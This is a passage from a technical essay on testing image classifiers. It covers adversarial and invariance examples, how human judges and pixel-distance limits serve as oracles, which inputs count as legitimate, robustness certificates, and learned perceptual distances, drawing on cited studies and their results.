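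Small changes to a picture may sometimes alter what people see even without a time limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two tiny pictures with changes of at most 8 brightness steps. The changes had made an unusually robust classifier call a house a road and the sea a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the classifier. This is weak evidence, but if such cases are common, some of the failures that researchers count against robust networks are not disagreements with people.

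### How much a network accepts as a cat

The experiments on people concern images close to photographs or made to resemble something to a network. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at the whole range of images that a network confidently puts in one class. They call this range the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$:

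$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the network's score for the class and $D$ is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $D=3{,}072$.

To sample this range, they started with random static and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score for "cat", stopping when it passed 0.9. They repeated this from many starting points and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. Their first measure was the participation ratio,

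$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. If the samples vary equally in four directions and in no others, $d=4$. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, $d$ is close to 1. The second measure, based on the distance from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives a lower bound.

Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class had a participation ratio of about 10, while the images an ordinary network accepted had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The second measure gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the accepted images. With larger ImageNet pictures, the figure was roughly 20 for photographs and over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the images the network accepted.

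The word "exponential" refers to how the number of images grows with the number of directions. If each direction allowed only two settings, 20 directions would give about a million images, and 3,060 would give about $10^{921}$.

The result was similar for CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with text. Its ranges for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each had over 135,000 dimensions. Samples from both looked like static to people.

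Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more attack-resistant ones accepted a narrower range of images. Even the most resistant had a participation ratio of about 250. A few of its samples looked like horses, dogs or deer, and these came from classes with ratios between 80 and 140. None of the samples from a moderately resistant network were recognisable.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the figure for people describes existing photographs, not every image they would accept as a cat. People still recognise a cat through light grain, which can vary independently at every pixel. The set of images that people accept must therefore also extend in all 3,072 directions, though perhaps only a short way in most of them.

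The sampling method probably also contributes to the high figures. Random static already varies about equally in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to turn it into a "cat", the samples will vary in nearly the same way. The participation ratio would then mostly reflect how close the network's "cat" region is to any random starting point. That closeness is still striking, and the researchers also measured it directly. They found that the distance from static to the accepted region shrank towards zero as the participation ratio rose.

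These results limit how far the findings of Ilyas and colleagues can support the fourth view. A faint pattern can be good evidence of a cat in ordinary photographs, because cats and the pattern occur together there. Random static contains no cat, yet an ordinary network can classify it as a cat with more than 90% confidence. The defence that a network has detected a real pattern therefore works only for inputs similar to those on which the pattern proved useful.

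## Which inputs count as legitimate

A network whose only classes are cat, dog and fox has no right answer for random static. Huang and colleagues apply their definition of erroneous behaviour only to "legitimate" inputs, so whether the network has made an error can depend on whether static counts as legitimate. If it doesn't, the network has made no error, however confidently it classified the static as a cat. If it does, the human judge must also rank the three animals, and the network errs whenever the person happens to prefer a different one.

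Ordinary programs often reject unsuitable inputs. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) give the example of a function that computes the square roots of positive numbers and should report an error when given a negative number. An animal classifier, by contrast, does not reject a photograph of a car.

### Three readings

There are at least three ways to say what is wrong with static as a test, and they draw the line in different places.

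- From the intended data: the input could have come from the same source as the examples that the network was built to handle.
- Possible in the world: a camera or other sensor could deliver the input to the network in use.
- Recognisable to people: a person can confidently put the input in one of the classes. Riccio and Tonella adopt this reading and specify that the person should be an expert in the subject.

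Each reading admits something that another excludes.

| Input | From the intended data | Possible in the world | Recognisable as one of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a car, for an animal classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a dog, edited to look like a cartoon | No | No | Yes |
| The ImageNet kneepad that cropping reduced to a white patch | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is debatable, because a cartoon dog could appear on a poster in front of the camera. Almost any image could appear that way, so this reading needs some idea of which inputs the network is likely to receive. Riccio and Tonella note that noise spread over single pixels rarely occurs unless the camera is broken, and conclude that such images are more useful for testing security than ordinary performance.

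Testers mostly check whether people can recognise the input. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) says testers commonly check by hand that generated images are recognisable and that a person could label them with confidence. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also measures realism, because a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even if people can identify the object in it.

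### A study of generated tests

The problem is pressing for programs that generate tests, such as DeepXplore by Pei and colleagues, because nobody looks at their images before the network classifies them. Riccio and Tonella compared five such generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing picture, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter numbers inside an image-generating network, and DeepJanus converts a digit into a set of curves and bends them.

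Riccio and Tonella ran the generators on handwritten digits, on photographs of house numbers and, except for DeepJanus, on ImageNet. Each picture was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, but the network under test had classified it as something else. Two of 220 online workers judged each picture. For digits, they could choose any digit or say that the picture did not show one. For ImageNet, they could choose "pizza", the network's label, another real object or no real object. The researchers discarded pictures if the two workers disagreed about their validity.

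The first figure in each table cell is the share of the remaining pictures that people accepted as valid. The second is the share of those valid pictures that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
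| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

A valid image is still a bad test if it no longer shows the digit it is labelled as. Most of the house numbers Sinvad generated looked real, but only 9% of the valid ones still looked like a 5. If people and the network both read such an image as a 1, Sinvad reports a failure because the expected label is still 5.

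Newer generators seem to do better on single objects, as the *DILLEMA* figures for ImageNet suggested. In *DILLEMA*'s driving scenes, however, assessors confirmed that pedestrians were still there in only 11 of the 13 cases on which they reached a consensus.

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a second network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. This network learns from the same pictures as the classifier, so it should rebuild familiar kinds of pictures well and strange ones badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the check rejects the input. The checks differ mainly in how they set the limit on this difference. DAIV needs a collection of unsuitable pictures for comparison, while SelfOracle needs only a target rate of false alarms.

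On average, the two checks agreed with people about validity 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the pictures, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time by the same average. On ImageNet, both checks accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people saw as incoherent patchworks.

The checks did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People agreed with each other on 93 of these, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted, SelfOracle rejected 60, and both checks accepted all 18 that people rejected. The false alarms probably occurred because every digit in the original collection has a black background, while DeepXplore can turn the background grey. People ignore this change, but the second network was never trained to rebuild a grey background.

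The checks and the people can disagree and both be correct by their own standards, because the checks apply the first reading and the people applied the third. A 5 on a grey background, for example, is unlike the training data but easy to read. Neither verdict can therefore replace the other, although *XMutant* (2025), which describes a later generator, relies on SelfOracle to judge images because SelfOracle agreed closely with people in a large comparison of generators.

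### Images that people cannot recognise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave concrete evidence for the worry about static. They started from random images, altered them at random and kept the alterations that raised a network's score for some class. Within 50 rounds, a network for recognising handwritten digits classified images that looked nothing like digits as digits, with at least 99.99% confidence.

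Static that fooled the ImageNet network was harder to produce. After 20,000 rounds, the network's median confidence was about 22%, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A second method, which drew regular patterns instead of static, raised the median to 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns shared features with their class. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures and were surprised that most were unrecognisable.

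Those networks are now very old, but the weakness has lasted, as Salvatore and colleagues showed in 2026.

Under the third reading, none of these images is legitimate, so the network has made no error on any of them. This result is strange because the network labels them with 99.99% confidence. The objection is to this confidence, which the definition of erroneous behaviour does not consider.

### Letting the judge answer "none of these"

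One remedy is to give the human judge an extra answer. With $K$ classes, $\mathcal{H}$ would return $K+1$ scores, with the last for "none of these". Riccio and Tonella's workers had this option, and *XMutant* gave a similar one to a language model, which could call an altered film review "positive", "negative" or "invalid". A separate answer for "cannot tell" is also useful. If the classes are cat, dog and fox, "none of these" fits a clear photograph of a teapot, but a very dark photograph may well show a fox that nobody can make out.

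A tester can then use "none of these" to filter inputs or treat it as the correct answer. Filtering removes static from the test, so the network's answer to it never counts as an error. If "none of these" is the correct answer, "cat" is an error for static, and a network with no way to decline will always fail. Filtering is reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is a bad choice for a lock that recognises faces or fingerprints. Nguyen and colleagues point out that someone might get past such a system with an image that means nothing to bystanders, so the test should require the lock to reject static.

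Without the extra answer, a guess looks the same as recognition. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people often matched the network's labels, but they had to choose from a list. Several of those experiments used images by Nguyen and colleagues. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed people ten of the same images with four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the others shared some visible feature with the image. Guessing would give 25%. One image was a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". It seems people had mostly been ruling out labels that did not fit.

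Dujmović and colleagues also recalculated the earlier results with 48 labels. People had matched the network on about 10% of the images, and none of the 335 participants had matched it on half of them. The original measure was the share of people who beat chance, and by that measure about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. People did no better than chance on static that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves.

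Networks can also have a "none of these" class, but it is hard to teach them what belongs there. Nguyen and colleagues added their unrecognisable images to the training data as a separate class. This failed for handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, they could still produce new images that the network accepted as digits with 99.99% confidence. It helped for ImageNet, where the network's median confidence in new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

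However, the ImageNet network had apparently learned to detect the drawing method rather than whether a picture shows anything recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same method, and it put 45 of them in the new class.

### Right answers to unrecognisable pictures

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by changing each picture by at least a set distance while keeping the network's answer correct:

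$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\ge\varepsilon, \qquad n(x')=y,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. At the largest distance, the change was about as big as the picture itself. The network still gave the right answer every time, with almost complete confidence. Five people tried to classify the same tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, and they could answer "cannot tell".

| Distance from the original | Network correct | People correct | "Cannot tell" | Human judgements |
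|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 7% | 40 |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 11% | 19 |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 37% | 19 |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 78% | 23 |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 83% | 12 |

This is a pilot study, and the last row is based on 12 judgements: ten "cannot tell", one right and one wrong. Still, the decline is too steep to be due to sampling chance.

How well the network does at distance 16 depends on the scoring rules. It makes no errors when scored against the stored labels. If only recognisable pictures count as legitimate, there are almost none left to score. If "cannot tell" counts as the judge's answer, the network is wrong about nearly all the pictures.

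The perfect score means little, because Borji used the network's own scores to decide how to change each picture. A second network, which is a fairer test, recognised 48.5% of the pictures at distance 16, so some information about the original object had survived. But a second network recognised none of the larger photographs with the heaviest changes.

Borji's results also suggest that the first reading would be hard to enforce automatically. Checks based on the network's confidence flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures. A check that measured how far each picture's features inside the network were from those of ordinary pictures flagged all of them. But when Borji changed the attack to also keep that distance small, the check flagged none, and the network still gave the original answer at least 99% of the time.

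### The circularity

If an input is legitimate only when people can confidently classify it, no test can show that people do worse than a network. This rule excludes inputs that people can't confidently classify, and on the rest the human answer is correct by definition.

Suppose radiologists can read 900 of 1,000 scans, and two networks each agree with them on 95% of those. On the other 100, biopsies show that the first network is right 90% of the time and the second 50%. If only the scans radiologists can read count as legitimate inputs, both networks score 95%, and the test misses a difference that would matter to a hospital.

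The restriction makes more sense when the aim is to test whether AI systems fail at things people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built such a test from 544 questions, more than half of them about pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

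To make sure the questions were easy, the researchers gave each original question to four people, who had pen and paper but no calculator or web search. They dropped a group if fewer than three of the four answered correctly, which removed 64 of the 315 candidate groups. They removed another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults. Human accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidates and 90.8% on the final set, where the three-out-of-four rule guaranteed at least 75%.

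The filter removed questions on which people did badly, whether or not AI systems could answer them. On one candidate question, about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the AI models almost always got right. A second filter worked against the models by keeping only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed at least once. The results therefore cannot show whether people or models are better at simple questions in general.

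The test is not fully circular, however, because answers are compared with a reference answer rather than with what most people said. People got 50 of 544 answers wrong on the final set, for an accuracy of 90.8%. Twelve of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested were more accurate than that on a single try, although people answered only the original question in each group.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They did worse on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a group correctly on all four tries. The five averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

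The consistency score is harsh by design. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be right. With one wrong answer among the six, that chance is

$$\binom{5}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}=\frac{5}{15}=\frac13,$$

so a single slip in the 24 answers to a group costs two-thirds of the group's score. Nobody has measured people in this way. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent slips, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real slips are probably not independent, but the 85.8% should not be read as a shortfall from a human score of 100%.

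About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position, direction or path, or a miscount. A language model classified the errors by cause, and a second one put the share at 72%. Extra reasoning helped little on visual questions, raising the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions. People, by contrast, had done best on the visual candidate questions.

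Most of the questions with pictures used AI-generated images, and others used diagrams, screenshots and photographs. The people's answers show that the pictures are recognisable, but Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that generated images can contain artefacts and do not cover the full range of natural photographs. Some of the visual failures may therefore be open to challenge under the first two readings of "legitimate".

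## Whether closeness in pixels can replace a human judge

People label pictures slowly, so most testers assume that a slight change to a picture would not change a person's answer. If someone has labelled a photograph "cat", these testers also count an altered copy with nearly the same pixel values as a cat.

Huang and colleagues rely on this assumption in their traffic-light example, and they also build it into a general rule for testing robustness. A network is robust around an input if its answer stays the same under small changes to that input. Let $D$ be a set of correctly labelled inputs. A test input $x$ passes the rule if

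$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert_p\le d\quad\text{for some } x_0\in D,$$

where $d$ is a chosen limit. The label of $x_0$ then serves as the expected answer for $x$, and nobody has to look at $x$. If $d$ is so large that $x$ lies within it of both a cat and a dog, the rule gives two expected answers. Huang and colleagues say that a distance should ideally reflect human perception, and that researchers use pixel distances because perception is hard to measure.

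### Three ways to measure a change

Three pixel distances are common in this research:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed, however much each one changed.

The table applies them to two changes to a picture of four pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

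| Change to each pixel | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two changes are equally large by $L_2$, but the first is smaller by $L_\infty$ and larger by $L_0$. For photographs, researchers usually write $L_\infty$ limits as fractions of 255, so a limit of 8/255 means no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness steps.

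None of these distances depends on where the changed pixels are. Twenty altered pixels scattered over the background of a handwritten 3 look like dust, but twenty in the right places can turn the 3 into a 5.

### Why a fixed limit fails

That 3 comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues' *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the most thorough examination of the shortcut. They write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the human label of an input $x$, with $\mathcal{O}(x) = \bot$ if people cannot label it. They distinguish two kinds of failure within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an input $x$ that the network $f$ classifies correctly.

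A sensitivity example is an altered input $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*)\neq f(x),\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

This is the usual adversarial example, but without the condition that the human answer stays the same. Researchers commonly omit that condition because they assume every change within $\varepsilon$ satisfies it.

An invariance example is an altered input with

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\bot,\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

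In an invariance example, the person's answer changes to another class but the network's does not. Without the limit on the distance between the two images, any ordinary 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance example for every correctly classified 8.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the human judge if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any input outside it. In symbols, whenever $\mathcal{O}(x)=\mathcal{O}(x_1)=y$ and $\mathcal{O}(x_2)\neq y$,

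$$\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2).$$

Pixel distances do not match how different two images look to a person. In one of the paper's examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes a photograph by an $L_2$ distance of 19, but a random change of the same size is invisible.

No single limit on the number of changed pixels works when a digit can shift position. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 alters 20 pixels, while moving the 3 slightly to one side alters 60 but leaves it a 3. A limit low enough to exclude the 5 also excludes the shifted 3.

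- If a network is robust to changes of up to 10 pixels, it may still misread the shifted 3.
- If it is robust to changes of up to 60 pixels, it must read the shifted 3 correctly, but it must also call the 5 a 3.

Any limit large enough to cover the shifted 3 also covers the 5, which makes an error on the 5 unavoidable. A smaller limit leaves out the shifted 3, but the network could still read it correctly for some other reason, such as training on shifted digits.

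### Why a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for cats, dogs and foxes. They can store one picture of each and give any new picture the class of the nearest stored one. Alignment guarantees that a new picture of a dog is closer to the stored dog than to the stored cat or fox, and likewise for the other classes, so this program never makes a mistake.

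Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance between two pictures, which is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they do not.

The second half of the proof shows how strict the alignment requirement is. If dogs, wolves and teapots are separate classes, a chihuahua and a husky are identical under that distance, while a husky is as far from a wolf as from a teapot. People would not call the chihuahua and the husky more alike than the husky and the wolf, so even a perfect measure of how similar pictures look to people would be misaligned.

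The result rules out a distance that could replace the human judge everywhere, but a tester might still rely on distance only for changes too small to affect anyone's answer. Whether the limits researchers use are small enough is an empirical question.

### Testing the limits on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task on which researchers had made networks robust to fairly large changes.

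To turn an 8 into another digit with few altered pixels, their program rotated, shifted, stretched and slanted training images of other digits until one overlapped the 8 as closely as possible. It then grouped the pixels that differed, tried changing only some of the groups, and used an image-generating network to choose the most convincing result. For the $L_\infty$ version, the program changed each pixel's value by at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards its value in an image of a chosen digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

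Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original one.

| Images | Share that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| $L_0$, automatic | 55% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

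The successful $L_0$ attacks typically altered 25 of the 784 pixels. For the hand-made images, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the success rate from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The automatic figure of 37% therefore reflects the program's limitations more than what a limit of 0.4 allows.

The researchers then tested several networks on the images that had changed people's answers. The table compares an ordinary network with Binary-ABS, one of the most robust networks of the time. The first two columns of numbers show accuracy under attack as it is usually measured, against the original labels. The last two show how often each network gave the new human label.

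| Limit | Ordinary, original label | Binary-ABS, original label | Ordinary, new human label | Binary-ABS, new human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 0% | 63% | 80% | 47% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.3 | 0% | 77% | 33% | 0% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.4 | 0% | 60% | 51% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is far better by the usual measure but far worse on images that people now put in a different class. All five robust networks tested did worse than the ordinary one on these images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported a similar gap, with 38% agreement for a robust network and 54% for an ordinary one.

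The side effect also extended further past the training limit than the benefit did. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 correctly classified 92% of images attacked at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. Training with a limit of 0.2 made a network more likely to miss real changes of class at 0.3 and above.

### What a certificate proves

Some networks come with a mathematical proof of robustness, called a certificate. For one MNIST network, other researchers had proved that on at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make the network output anything other than the correct original label.

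Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automatically generated images with a limit of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

One would expect these figures from a network that almost never changes its answer. People changed their label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so they kept it for 63% and 12%.

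The proof is valid. It shows that the network's answer stays the same under any change of up to 0.4, but the answer stays correct only if the digit people see also stays the same. The proof cannot show that, because it concerns the network's weights and not human perception. Calling the result "87% robust accuracy" assumes that no such change alters the digit, and the hand-made images show that some do.

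### Overly robust features

These networks ignore changes that people notice, but they still classify about 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with "overly robust" features, which predict the label within a dataset and survive large changes to the image, but which people don't rely on. The non-robust features studied by Ilyas and colleagues also predict the label, but small changes destroy them.

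The paper gives a simplified task with two classes, $z=+1$ and $z=-1$. People judge by the sign of a feature $x_1=z/2$, so a change of just over 0.5 can reverse their answer. A second feature, $x_2$, is also $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class with probability

$$\frac{1+1/k}{2}.$$

In the real world, $k$ is large. With $k=100$, the second feature matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. But researchers tidy their datasets by leaving out unusual examples, which can strengthen accidental links between features and classes. If $k$ is 1.02 in the tidied data, the second feature matches the class 99% of the time.

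A network that uses only $x_2$ then scores about 99% on the dataset, and it keeps that score even if an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. But changes of that size can also push $x_1$ past zero, which changes people's answer without changing the network's.

The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 plays a similar role in MNIST. It is fairly informative about whether a digit is an 8, though it should be a poor way to recognise one because people write the same digit with thick and thin pens. It is also very robust, because a change of at most 0.4 cannot move a black pixel (0) or a white one (1) across 0.5.

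Ordinary testing cannot reveal this weakness if the test images were standardised in the same way as the training images. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of such digits might not contain their altered images.

The explanation also suggests varying the features that should not matter as a remedy. The researchers slightly rotated and shifted digits, then added the worst-case pixel changes and trained networks on the results. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered images, but those trained with large limits on the pixel changes still did worse than a network with no defence.

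Another option is to train on invariance examples directly. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network was fairly robust to both kinds of failure when it trained on both kinds of example at once, but not when it trained on one after the other. The study also found that the earlier program for generating invariance examples mislabelled them, so the researchers used human labels instead.

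### The usual limit for photographs

A limit of 0.4 on digits is extreme, and a defender of the shortcut could say that researchers are more careful with photographs. The standard $L_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10's tiny photographs is 8/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes changes of this size as imperceptible, but reports that some altered pictures look like another class at 16/255 and many do at 32/255.

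Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes within the 8/255 limit can leave a picture that no longer fits its label. They trained a network that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of 10,000 test pictures, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the network. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid.

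In 39% of those 727 pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers could see a clear example of that wrong class. Each of these counts as a failure of the network when scored against the original label. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out all 727, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49%.

They also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered pictures, assuming that people would correctly label every picture the network did. Three raters from one research team are a weak basis for a human standard. They also misread some of the unaltered pictures, so the attack may not explain every failure. But the rule for validity was lenient, and even if half of the 727 were really valid, the shortcut would still have been wrong about hundreds of pictures.

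The two papers may disagree because the effect on people depends on which network the attacker is trying to fool. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), online workers sorted altered pictures into nine categories. Changes designed to fool ordinary networks hardly affected their answers, but when changes of the same size were designed with robust networks, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category at an $L_2$ distance of 30. Fooling a robust network often requires altering something that people also use. The same limit on pixel distance therefore becomes a less reliable substitute for a human judge as networks become more robust.

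A theorem by Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, applies to any rule that sorts all possible images of $n$ by $n$ pixels into classes, including a human judge who always gives the same image the same answer. In every class but one, a change with an $L_2$ size of order $\sqrt{n}$ is enough to move nearly all the images into another class. But the theorem counts every possible image equally, and most of the images that people would accept as a cat are probably very grainy ones near the limit of recognition. It therefore does little to show that such small changes must also alter people's judgements of clear photographs.

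Training with too large a limit also directly harms the network. In an example from Addepalli and colleagues, a picture of a frog altered by up to 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but the usual method trains the network to answer "frog" with full confidence. When they doubled the limit from 8/255 to 16/255, one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81% to 65%. Their own method trains the network towards a mixture of answers only when a change seems to alter the class. Asking people during training would be too expensive, so the method uses the network's own prediction instead of human judgments.

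### Distances learned from human judgements

Other researchers have tried to replace pixel distances with ones that better match human vision. A widely used example is LPIPS. It passes two pictures through a trained network, records the activity of the units in each layer, rescales these numbers and measures the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2,$$

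where $\phi(x)$ is the rescaled list for picture $x$. Some versions also weight the units to fit people's judgements of similarity.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) asked online workers how noticeable seven types of alteration were, including recolouring and slight warping, and found that LPIPS matched their judgements well. They then trained a network to withstand changes that were small as measured by LPIPS. On 100 ImageNet classes, this network was right 32.5% of the time when an attacker could choose among five types of alteration not used in its training. Networks trained to withstand changes limited in $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ distance were right 0.5% and 12.3% of the time.

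This is an improvement, but LPIPS measures how visible a change is, not whether the class has changed. A bright sticker on a photograph of a dog is easy to see, but the photograph still shows a dog. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such cases, so a test based on LPIPS would miss them.

Learned distances also come from neural networks, so attackers can fool them too. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured how often several learned distances matched people's choice of which of two pictures was more like a third. They then altered the third picture by at most 4 brightness steps per pixel to make the distance give the wrong answer. The NIGHTS collection compares whole scenes, while BAPPS compares distorted versions of small image patches.

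| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS, a hardened LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| Robust version of CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The robust version of CLIP holds up well against attack on NIGHTS, but BAPPS is more relevant to testing with altered images because it compares pictures with distorted copies of themselves. On BAPPS, an attacker can still make the best distances wrong about 70% of the time, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. These distances are themselves computed by networks, so a tester who uses one to judge another network is partly measuring how far the two share a weakness.

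### Distances that depend on direction

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, start from the observation that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Blur, noise and stronger colours can each alter some pixels of a rose hip photograph by 240 of 255 steps and leave it a rose hip, while another change of the same $L_\infty$ size turns it into something else. Their distance therefore measures how far a change $\delta$ moves a picture towards examples of other classes:

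$$d(x,\delta)=\max_u\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Each $u$ is the direction from $x$ to a stored training picture of another class, $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change goes in that direction, and $g(x,u)$ is half the distance to the stored picture. If $x$ is a photograph of a cat and a stored picture of a dog is 40 units away, a change of 10 units straight towards the dog picture scores $10/20=0.5$. A change of the same size at right angles to that direction scores 0 for that picture. The final score is the highest over all the stored pictures.

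Muthukumar and colleagues compared 150 kinds and strengths of common distortion with changes that replaced one photograph with another from a different class. No $L_\infty$ limit could exclude the replacements without also excluding many harmless distortions. Their distance and DreamSim could both separate most of the distortions from the replacements, but their distance did not need a large network or human judgements of similarity.

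However, swapping one whole photograph for another is an easy case. The experiment did not include ambiguous pictures, such as the frog that looks partly like a deer, and testers need the most help with those. The stored pictures also cover only some of the ways a picture can change class, and the researchers chose the factor of one half as a rule of thumb. They prove that a change of class would never count as small under an ideal version of the distance, but computing that version requires knowing the correct class of every possible picture.

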